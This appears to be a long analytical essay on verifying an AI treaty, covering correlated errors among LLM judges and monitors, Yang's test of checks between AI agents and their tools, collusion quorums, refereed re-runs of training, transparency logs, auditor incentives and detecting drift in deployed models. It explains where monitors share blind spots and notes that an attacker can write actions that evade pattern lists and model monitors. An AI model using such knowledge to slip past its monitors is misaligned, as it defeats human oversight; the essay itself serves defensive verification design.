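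Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, blamed the students' casual methods. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited a UCLA study of six programs that had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had not tested independence or published failure rates. They added that different faults can cause programs to fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many of the coinciding failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs.

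The better evidence in their favour is a repetition led by David Eckhardt of NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its 20 programs, written by a method closer to the one the critics recommended, did not fail independently either. According to its abstract, redundancy is useful in hardware because parts wear out independently, and its value for software depends on how far design faults cause independent failures.

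Redundancy can still be useful, and neither experiment showed otherwise. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting groups of three programs failed on average 4 times in 100,000, compared with 70 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about 0.1 times in 100,000. Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, a worthwhile gain, but a designer who multiplied the failure rates would have expected a factor of more than 600.

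### Language models as monitors

If AI programs judge many of B's answers, as Cankaya expects, A and C might each use a language model and treat agreement between the models as strong evidence. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the weaker that evidence is.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Some of the excess arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but shared errors are just as harmful to a verifier when they have this cause.

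Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. When they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions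 the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. All nine judges favoured models that resembled themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. If A's judge resembles B's model, it may therefore approve the mistakes it was meant to find.

How much is a panel of such judges worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

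k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

With nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. Five judges provide almost two, and adding more similar judges can never raise the total above 1/0.391, or 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose errors are equally and positively correlated. The judges' errors in this experiment were considerably more correlated than those in the example of A, C and the neutral agency, where the blind spot produces a correlation of only 0.21.

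All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, about the same as its best member, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat it. The researcher had deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' apparent errors are matters of opinion. But human annotators' errors on the same questions were much less correlated than the judges'.

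Better ways of combining votes do little to close the gap between a panel of judges and truly independent voters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that a rule that treats judges as independent can remain inferior even with infinitely many of them, because it counts repeated evidence as new. The paper recommends discounting agreement among judges that share a weakness. This can stop A from being overconfident, but it can't supply the right answer when every judge has missed it. The two established methods Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap.

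The closest experiment to a monitoring system is Yang's test of the checks that companies place between an AI agent and its tools. It used 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a list of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
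| Pattern list and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The pattern list was less accurate than the alternative, but pairing with it gave better results. Accuracy alone also did not predict how much an addition would help. Adding patterns for cloud services cut the list's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of cases by itself but caught a few that such panels missed.

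The result supports combining different mechanisms, but only for ordinary cases. On a separate collection where every check missed most of the actions, the pattern list and a model were only about halfway between failing together and failing independently. Nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the checks. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and can also target the models. B would look for a violation that all the monitors miss, so its actions would differ from a random sample.

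### What the monitors would share

Monitors of AI can share much more than a way of thinking. The table lists the main things that monitors belonging to A, C and a neutral agency could share.

| Shared element | Monitors that depend on it | How they could fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Records signed by B's chips, and re-runs by A and C on the same kind of chip | One flaw or back door affects all of them |
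| Firmware, the low-level software in a device | All chips or meters that run the same version | One bug makes them all omit the same activity |
| Cloud company | Laboratories that rent their computers or models from it | One outage or unannounced change reaches all of them |
| Time source | Meters, taps and entry logs that take their timestamps from one clock | A wrong time makes honest records conflict, or hides a real conflict |
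| Evaluation contractor | All authorities that rely on its tests | One mistake in setting up a test gives them all the same wrong result |
| Base model | AI judges that different companies built on it | They inherit the same weaknesses |
| Data from the prover | Everyone who analyses B's records | One missing or false record misleads them all |

Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a weakness of on-chip verification. These suppliers could also affect other layers if A's own equipment contained their chips.

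A shared contractor can make one piece of evidence look like three. Suppose A, C and the neutral agency each publish a report that B's model passed a weapons test, and all three hired the same company to run it. The reports may discuss the result differently, but they all rely on one test. If the company makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its tests, a fourth customer's report won't reduce that risk, but a second contractor that builds the test from scratch might.

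Shared data has a similar effect when several bodies investigate one incident. If they all receive their logs from B, they can correct one another's errors of analysis, and a disagreement would be informative. But none of them can notice an event that B left out of the logs. The number of sources of evidence depends on what data each body had, who selected it, and whether the body could collect more. The hashes from Cankaya's gateway would count as another source, because A's own processor makes them as the traffic passes.

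In Yang's experiment, three of the four language models happened to come from one company through one piece of software. In 50 of 112 batches for one of these models, the company used a different version from the one requested, and in 36 of those batches the only sign was a field recording which model had answered. Without that field, Yang would have attributed the answers to the wrong model. A verifier that rents the models it uses as judges could have the same problem without knowing it.

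### Measuring and reducing shared failures

An agreement could require monitors to use different chip makers, model families and methods. The evidence suggests that this helps but does not make their failures fully independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested N-version programming with twelve language models as the programmers. Mixing models made failures less similar, whereas changing the instructions to the same model had almost no effect. Majority voting still brought less than half the improvement it would have if failures had been independent, and no group of models beat the best single one.

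In a more favourable example from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), voting among three programs written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The paper also explains that different company names are weak evidence of independence, because developers train on overlapping public texts, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring the correlation between failures directly and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes.

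Compliance with a rule requiring diverse monitors is easy to check, but it doesn't show how many violations every monitor would miss. If A can add only one monitor, Yang's results favour one that uses a different mechanism, such as fixed rules alongside a language model, over a second language model from a different company.

A dependency map extends the table above. For each monitor, A lists the hardware, software, data, contractors and staff it needs, then marks everything that appears more than once. The map can show how many monitors would fail if one element did. If three of five monitors rent computers from one cloud company and the quorum is three, an outage there leaves A unable to make a finding. However, the map contains only known links. It would not have linked the Google and Writer models, and it can't show that a small data centre is hard to find with either of two unrelated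 methods.

A can plant test violations to measure how often monitors miss the same thing. An outside team creates harmless records or workloads that technically break the rules, without telling the monitors which ones they are. B has to consent to tests at its sites. The team can hash the list of tests beforehand and give both sides the hash, so that B can't later pass off a real violation as a test.

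Planting 100 violations for the three monitors from before would usually show whether they share the 5 per cent blind spot. All three should miss about one violation if their misses are independent, and about five if they have the blind spot. Four or more joint misses would happen less than 1 per cent of the time under independence and about 79 per cent with the blind spot. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the difference, since each catches 80 per cent either way.

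Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when lives depend on extremely low failure rates. The usual standard for aircraft is one failure in a billion hours, which would take far too long to test. Verification is easier in this respect because A can deter B with detection rates that a few hundred tests can measure.

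Planted violations are a weaker guide to what a determined cheat would do. The results apply only to the kinds of violation the team thought of, so a blind spot the team shares with the monitors will stay hidden. Cankaya notes that an attacker could also practise in secret on a copy of the verification equipment, and would then use only what had worked reliably. The tests should therefore include attempts by specialists who have studied the monitors and are looking for something every monitor misses.

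N-variant systems run several copies of one program on the same input. The designers alter each copy so that a certain kind of attack can't succeed on all of them. For example, one copy may keep its data in the lower half of the computer's memory addresses and another in the upper half. An attack that depends on a particular address then works on at most one copy, so the copies behave differently and a comparison program raises an alarm.

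Knight and Leveson noted in their 1986 paper that hardware designers look for common failures and change their designs to remove them, rather than hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes. In Cankaya's evaluation room, A could run altered copies of the checking software on its own cluster. This would protect against an attack hidden in B's records if the alteration covers that kind of attack. The system can detect and count disagreements between copies, but their absence doesn't show that the answer is right.

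If the original program contains a mistake in its logic, every copy contains it too. A mistake in the rules likewise affects every monitor that enforces them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a group of models of any size still judges against a specification that it did not write and cannot question. If A and B's agreement leaves reinforcement learning out of its definition of a training run, then A, C and the neutral agency can all work perfectly and still approve a run that reinforcement learning takes over the limit.

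## Collusion and agreement without a referee

The monitors from A, C and the neutral agency have so far made mistakes but reported honestly. If B bribes one of them, or if A and C are secretly allied, the honest monitors have to agree on what everyone reported and, separately, find out whether those reports are true.

Suppose a site in B draws 10 megawatts, but its only power meter reads 6. If all three monitors exchange signed copies of that reading, they will agree on a false figure. Now suppose the meter is accurate, but the official who reads it tells A that it shows 10 and C that it shows 6. A and C may accuse each other of lying for weeks, even though the meter shows the right figure.

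An agreement procedure can deal with a dishonest participant, but it can't correct a faulty instrument. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease point out that such a procedure guarantees only that everyone uses the same value, which may be meaningless if it comes from a faulty instrument. They recommend using several instruments for important measurements. The monitors would still need the procedure, because a faulty instrument can give different readings to different monitors. This can happen even on a shared wire, if the signal is so weak that some receivers read it as a 0 and others as a 1.

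### Why one liar can defeat three parties

Suppose the neutral agency inspects B's site and sends its verdict to A and C, who then compare what they received. They want two guarantees. Honest recipients must end up with the same verdict, and if the agency is honest, it must be the verdict that the agency sent. If messages are unsigned, anyone who passes one on can change it. One liar among the three then makes the guarantees impossible, as two situations show:

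- The agency honestly sends "violation" to both. C lies and tells A that it received "compliant".
- The agency lies, sending "violation" to A and "compliant" to C. C honestly tells A that it received "compliant".

In both situations, A hears "violation" from the agency and "compliant" from C. When the agency is honest, A has to accept "violation". Because A can't tell the situations apart, it also has to accept "violation" when the agency is lying. By the same reasoning, C has to accept the "compliant" that the agency sent it. Two honest states then hold opposite verdicts.

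A fourth party, D, solves the problem. A, C and D each tell the other two what the agency sent, and each accepts the majority version of the three it holds. If D is the liar, A has "violation" from both the agency and C, and possibly something else from D, so the majority is right. If the agency is the liar, A, C and D are honest and all hold the same three versions, so they reach the same verdict.

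In general, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to tolerate m liars. The proof reduces larger groups to the three-party case. If six parties could tolerate two liars, three states could each play two of the six, and one lying state would account for only two liars. The three states could then tolerate one liar, which is impossible. The same limit applies to approximate agreement. Lamport and his co-authors describe the parties as generals around a besieged city, and the generals would still need 3m + 1 members if they only had to attack within ten minutes of one another.

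Signatures change the result because nobody can alter a signed verdict without detection. If the agency sends A a signed "violation" and C a signed "compliant", the two states exchange the messages and both see that the agency lied. They then apply a rule they chose in advance, such as ordering a new inspection. Three parties can now reach agreement despite one liar, and larger groups can do so despite any number of liars.

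The signed version still works only if honest parties can reach one another. If every message between A and D passes through liars, the liars can drop it. The parties also need a deadline and roughly synchronised clocks to notice that a message is missing, and serial numbers to stop someone from reusing last month's verdict.

Lamport and colleagues make no assumption about why parties lie or how likely they are to do it. The liars may coordinate perfectly and even sign for one another. With unsigned messages, the designer has to choose in advance the maximum number of liars to tolerate, and the guarantee fails if there are more. Four states can tolerate one liar, but if two of them are secret allies, both may lie. Signed messages remove this limit on agreement, but they don't ensure that the verdict is true. If B bribes the agency, every honest state will agree that the agency signed "compliant",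 even if that is false.

### How many monitors a cheat has to corrupt

Once the monitors agree on who reported what, they still have to decide whether the reports amount to a violation. Let n be the number of monitors and q the quorum for a finding. If every honest monitor sees the violation, B has to corrupt n − q + 1 monitors to suppress the finding, because that leaves only q − 1 honest ones. A has to corrupt q monitors to invent a finding.

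| Monitors | Quorum | Colluders needed to suppress a true finding | Colluders needed to invent a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so changing the quorum makes one kind of collusion harder only by making the other easier. With a quorum of two among five, A and one ally could frame B. B would therefore probably insist on three, even though we saw earlier that a quorum of two catches most violations and makes few accidental false findings. B would also count monitors by alliance rather than by organisation, since three monitors from the same military bloc might act as one.

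### Settling a dispute with one honest computer

Parties can settle a dispute about a calculation by checking it instead of voting, which would let two dishonest computers outvote an honest one. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) uses this fact in a method called refereed delegation. A client gives the same computation to several servers and can identify the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest.

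If two servers start from the same point and finish with different answers, they must first diverge at some step. Each server commits to its intermediate results with hashes, and a referee compares the hashes from the halfway point. If they match, the servers diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. For a computation of a million steps, about 20 rounds of halving leave a single step. The referee carries out that step itself and sees which server got it wrong. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and found it practical on commercial clouds.

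Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to AI, where one intermediate state can take up many gigabytes and a single training step may still be too much for the referee. Suppose two companies, which *Verde* calls trainers, each run the same 8,000 training steps and get different models:

1. Both trainers have saved a checkpoint every 400 steps. They send the referee the 20 hashes, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
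2. Both re-run the disputed 400 steps, this time hashing every 20. The referee again finds the first difference.
3. Both re-run the disputed 20 steps and hash each one, which identifies the step where they diverged.
4. Each trainer lists the individual operations in that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, with hashes of what went in and came out. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
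5. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the model's definition. If they disagree about the input, it traces the input to an earlier hash that both accepted. It has to calculate only if they agree on both and disagree about the output.

Each trainer repeats 420 of its 8,000 steps, or about 5 per cent. With 100 checkpoints at each level, the share falls to about 1 per cent, but storage for a model with eight billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Checking one operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Even the largest operation can be split into pieces that need only tens of megabytes of memory.

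The method works only if honest trainers get identical results. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. This leaves some of a chip's parallel units idle and slows the work.

| Model | Task | NVIDIA chip | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Training | A100 | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Training | T4 | 374% |
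| Llama, 1 billion | Training | A100 | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Fine-tuning | A100 | 126% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Inference | A100 | 98% |

Two trainers who each take 67 per cent longer use about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. The researchers estimate that a cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the run itself. Srivastava and colleagues' method of recording rounding choices slows training by only 20 to 40 per cent, but the trainer must store the choices, which came to 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

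RepOps has so far worked only on one chip at a time and with 32-bit numbers. Frontier developers train on thousands of chips and usually use numbers with fewer bits, so B could not yet apply it to a run covered by the treaty.

### What the referee has to do

In a treaty, B's record of a training segment and A's re-run of it could replace the two trainers' work. The method needs only one party to be honest, and their rivalry helps because A has no reason to endorse a false record from B, and B has every reason to expose a false re-run by A. But if both secretly wanted to exceed the limit, they could approve each other's records, leaving no dispute for the referee to settle. To protect itself, C would need its own computer in the process.

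If every trainer is dishonest and they give different answers, the referee proves all but one of them wrong and accepts the last answer, which is also false. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to have related faults, which could happen if, for instance, they rent the same data centre.

The referee can be the client or a small program on a blockchain, where many computers check each ruling. The blockchain version is unfinished, partly because the main platform can't handle the decimal arithmetic that AI models use. In either form, the referee compares hashes and sometimes runs one operation. If the trainers sign their hashes, anyone who receives the same messages can repeat the ruling, so a biased referee could be caught. The parties still depend on the referee to be available and to keep the inputs of the disputed operation secret. *Verde*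 also assumes that the referee already has the starting weights and training data. B is unlikely to give those to an outsider, so the referee would probably have to work in a guarded room like the one in Cankaya's design.

### Making sure everyone sees the same record

Refereed delegation and random sampling both rely on commitments that B made earlier. If B sends its nightly hash to each verifier separately, it can send A one hash and C another, and later show each verifier the record that matches the hash it received. If B signed its messages, A and C could expose this by comparing every hash.

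A public append-only log makes the comparison easier. The operator adds new entries at the end and never changes old ones. It combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the root, covers the whole log. In a log of a million entries, 20 intermediate hashes are enough to show that an entry is included. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

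A dishonest operator can keep two logs and show one to A and the other to C. Each log passes every test because nothing in it ever changes, so neither state can detect the split view alone. They need witnesses, independent parties who sign a root only if it extends the last one they signed. Readers reject any root that lacks enough signatures.

Suppose m of n witnesses are dishonest and a root needs q signatures. Two conflicting roots need 2q signatures between them, so at least 2q − n witnesses must sign both. Honest witnesses never sign both, so the split fails if 2q − n is greater than m. But q can't exceed n − m, or the dishonest witnesses could stop the log by refusing to sign. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 3m + 1, the same number as in Byzantine agreement without signatures. With four witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness can neither split the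 log nor stop it. With three witnesses, one dishonest witness can split the log if two signatures are required, or stop it if all three are.

Web browsers already rely on such logs. A browser can confirm that it has reached the real Google because a company called a certificate authority has issued a certificate vouching for the site's encryption key. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Under a system called certificate transparency, authorities now submit certificates to public logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without signed receipts from those logs. Google can search the logs for certificates that it never requested. Chrome requires receipts from at least two log operators, so the operators would usually have to collude to hide a false certificate from Google.

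AI records would be harder to police this way. Google can recognise a false certificate on sight, whereas B's log would contain only hashes, and nobody outside B can tell the hash of a false record from the hash of a true one. The log would prevent B from changing its records later or showing different versions to A and C, but A would still have to check samples of the records themselves.

### When only two parties are involved

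A and B may decide to verify each other without C, a neutral agency or outside witnesses. As the table of quorums shows, a single dishonest party can then always suppress a true finding or invent a false one. If both must approve a verdict, B can't clear itself and A can't frame B. But B can block every finding against itself, and A can keep B's model off the market by refusing to clear honest records. Cankaya's evaluation room has the same weakness, because the clusters must agree before a verdict can leave it.

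The agreement therefore has to say what a blocked verdict means. If it counts as compliance, B will always block, and if it counts as a violation, A will. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation treats a refusal to cooperate as a likely sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. This works when it is clear who refused, as when B can't produce the record behind a hash. But when two clusters give different results, outsiders can't tell which one is lying. If they disagree about arithmetic and results are exactly reproducible, a third cluster could referee a single operation, but that wouldn't settle whether an answer gave somebody forbidden help with a weapon.

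Choosing random samples creates another opportunity to block. When A and B generate random numbers jointly to draw a sample, whoever reveals its string last learns the result first. If B reveals last and sees that the sample covers a false record, it can claim its device has crashed. If the two sides then draw again, a round of checks that would have caught B half the time now catches it a quarter of the time. If B reveals first instead, A gains this advantage and could claim crashes until the sample covers records it wants to learn about. Cryptographers have proved that two parties can't remove the advantage completely by exchanging messages alone.

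### Fault or cheating?

B's device might really have crashed. A mismatched hash doesn't show whether B cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If B expects A to accept malfunction as an excuse, the threat of detection deters B less.

In the agreed procedure that Cankaya wants for such cases, each step would disclose more than the last. The draft asks what the steps could borrow from chemical, biological and nuclear verification. The tools described so far suggest one possible order:

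1. Repeat the check on the same record. A flipped bit should disappear, while a false record should fail again.
2. Run the check on different hardware and software, which should clear B if one program had a bug.
3. Narrow the dispute to one operation, as in *Verde*. This discloses a few megabytes of data and shows where the two calculations part.
4. Check more records from the same chips and the same week.
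5. Inspect the equipment and interview the people who ran it.

Some faults will remain after the early steps, so A also has to decide how many unexplained mismatches justify an accusation. Suppose A makes 3,200 checks, and one check in 10,000 produces such a mismatch even when B is honest. Suppose also that a cheating B falsifies one record in 1,000.

| Mismatches needed for an accusation | Chance of accusing an honest B | Chance of accusing a cheating B |
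|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 97% |
| 2 | 4% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 68% |

In the earlier example, deterring B required a gap of at least 25 percentage points. All of these rules achieve that, and a threshold of two gives the widest gap. But if A ran the same checks at each of a hundred honest sites, a threshold of two would produce about four false accusations, while a threshold of three would probably produce none. Whatever the threshold, B can hide a small amount of cheating among ordinary faults. If it falsifies only one record in 10,000, it looks like an operator with twice the usual fault rate. More reliable equipment therefore helps to catch cheats even if it has no security features.

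Disabling a monitor is harder to pass off as a fault. Cankaya notes that a disabled monitor stops sending hashes, which the verifier would notice. B would instead have to make that monitor and every other monitor of the same traffic produce plausible false hashes at the same time.

### Changing what auditors gain by lying

All these thresholds depend on how many monitors are willing to lie, which depends partly on who pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Even so, some audits cost less than the required measurements would have, which suggests that the auditors skipped some of them.

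The researchers and the state regulator randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other group, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about 900 dollars). Factories under the old system paid 24,000 on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.
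- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The changes reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

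Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms. The factories under the new rules also polluted less, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules placed 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' measurements.

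The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory can top up a fixed fee with a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

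### How much applies to AI auditors

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest, and a regulator could copy all four changes. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, and AI auditing differs in several ways that would matter.

A college can measure the same chimney with the same method ten days later, but the result of an AI test can depend on how the tester words the questions, and the developer may have changed the model in the meantime. A fair back-check would need a commitment to the exact model and test set-up. The factories also knew the dates of the main audits in advance and could have run their filters harder on those days. A developer who knows the date of an audit has the same opportunity.

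Back-checks are also less likely to catch a dishonest auditor who does few audits. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 factories a year. If it lied about all of them and the colleges re-examined each with a probability of 20 per cent, it would have less than a 4 per cent chance of escaping every back-check. An AI auditor with two clients a year would escape 64 per cent of the time. To be as likely to catch the AI auditor, a regulator would have to re-examine more than 80 per cent of its work. Random assignment is also weaker if only three firms are competent to examine a frontier model, since each developer would meet the same firm about every third year and could reward past leniency.

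The stakes are also much higher. A few hundred dollars changed auditors' behaviour in Gujarat, but the covert run in the earlier example was worth 10 billion dollars to B, so B could outbid any accuracy bonus. Gujarat's regulator also had power over factories that no regulator has over two rival states. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the study. The trial is therefore better evidence for national rules on AI companies than for a treaty. Under a treaty, A's inspectors have reasons to report B's violations whoever pays them, and the greater danger is that they invent violations.

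### People who could reveal the collusion

If B has to bribe three monitoring organisations instead of one, more people will also know about the bribery. Suppose ten people in each corrupt organisation know, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that somebody reports it is 18 per cent with one corrupt organisation and 45 per cent with three, which is well above the 25 per cent that would deter B.

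This calculation assumes that people decide independently. A threat against everyone's family could silence all 30 at once, and B would choose the most loyal people it could find. Baker and colleagues report that leading AI companies have sometimes suppressed whistleblowers. A programme that covers only the developer's staff would miss employees of an audit firm or testing laboratory who see their managers change a result.

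Cankaya suggests a similar safeguard for inspection teams. B could require each team to include people of different backgrounds who watch one another, which would make it harder for A to recruit a whole team as spies.

An informant may be mistaken or have a grudge, and B can call any accusation a lie. A report is much more useful if A can test it against a commitment. If an engineer says her laboratory changed a score, A can use the hash from that night to check whether the change came after the laboratory committed to the record. If the change came before the commitment, A will need the engineer's own copy of the original result or a fresh test of the same model.

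## Detecting drift in deployed models

A fresh test helps only if the deployed model is still the one the laboratory examined. Suppose B's public chat model passes a weapons test that A accepts in January. By June, B may have retrained the model, compressed it to save money or connected it to new tools. Any of these changes could make January's result out of date. A can notice some of them by using the service as a customer would.

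### Four kinds of drift

Drift can start in four places, and the evidence for it differs:

- **Weights.** B retrains the model, or serves another one under the same name. The replies change, though perhaps only slightly. A commitment to the weights would show the change directly if A could also tie each reply to that commitment.
- **Serving.** B compresses the model, routes some requests to a cheaper one, edits the system prompt (hidden instructions that the model reads before each request) or adds a filter that blocks certain answers. Tests from outside can show that replies have changed, but A usually needs B's records to find out why.
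- **Behaviour in use.** B leaves the model and its serving alone, but people use it differently or connect it to new tools. The evidence is in records of real use and in tests that include the same tools.
- **Computing.** B moves chips from serving customers to undeclared training. The replies may not change at all, so A depends on power meters, network taps and staff.

The third kind is easy to mistake for one of the first two. Suppose the model refuses 2 per cent of ordinary requests and 50 per cent of sensitive ones. If 6.25 per cent of requests are sensitive, it refuses 5 per cent overall. If that share doubles, it refuses 8 per cent, although the model has not changed. This large increase would appear in B's logs but not in the results from a fixed set of test prompts.

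A change in the model being served can also be a sign that chips are being used differently. If B uses 20,000 chips to answer customers and quietly switches to a model that needs a quarter of the computing, it frees 15,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would reach A and B's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 193 days.

### Noise and flawed tests

One changed answer to the same question is weak evidence of drift, because language models usually pick each token at random from several likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting.

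Even a very large difference in scores can mislead if the test is flawed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 500 numbers were prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. After testing numbers that were not prime, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had mostly changed which answer it favoured, and that Chen and colleagues had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability.

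Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would give. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when asked. Nobody disputed that the model had changed. A monitor could use the original test to detect a change, because the score shifted so much, but not to work out what the model could no longer do.

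The test can also drift. If A grades answers with a rented language model, the company providing it may change the version without notice, as happened to one of Yang's models. A can detect this by running the same test on a control, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that A keeps unchanged on its own machines. If the control's score also changes, the fault is probably in the test.

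### Comparing samples from a service

Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), treated the problem as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. For an open-weight model, the procedure is roughly this:

1. A sends the service a set of prompts and collects about ten answers to each.
2. A collects the same number from a reference copy on its own machines, with the same settings.
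3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, A counts the positions at which they agree. This gives a similarity score.
4. A adds the average similarity within the service's answers to the average within the reference's, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If answers within each set agree at 60 per cent of positions and answers from different sets agree at 50 per cent, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.2. If both sets come from the same source, it should be close to zero.
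5. A shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and repeats the calculation. If very few shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the sources probably differ.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference, and found a median of 77.4 per cent over a range of alterations. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's own weights. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, chance would explain only one or two of these. A provider may have compressed the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings, so the result doesn't show dishonesty.

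Small or partial changes are much harder to detect. If a provider sends a fraction f of requests to another model, the average difference shrinks to f times its full size, and detecting it takes about 1/f² times as many samples. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault that sent 0.8 per cent of requests for one Claude model to wrongly configured servers. A later change raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. By the 1/f² rule, detecting the fault at its worst would take about 39 times as many samples as detecting one that affected every request, and over 15,000 times as many at the start. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same server, so a monitor with a single account might have seen many bad replies or hardly any.

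Newer methods get more information from each request. Some services report how probable each token was, usually as a logarithm. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and compare the average log probabilities with earlier averages. They report that this can detect a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

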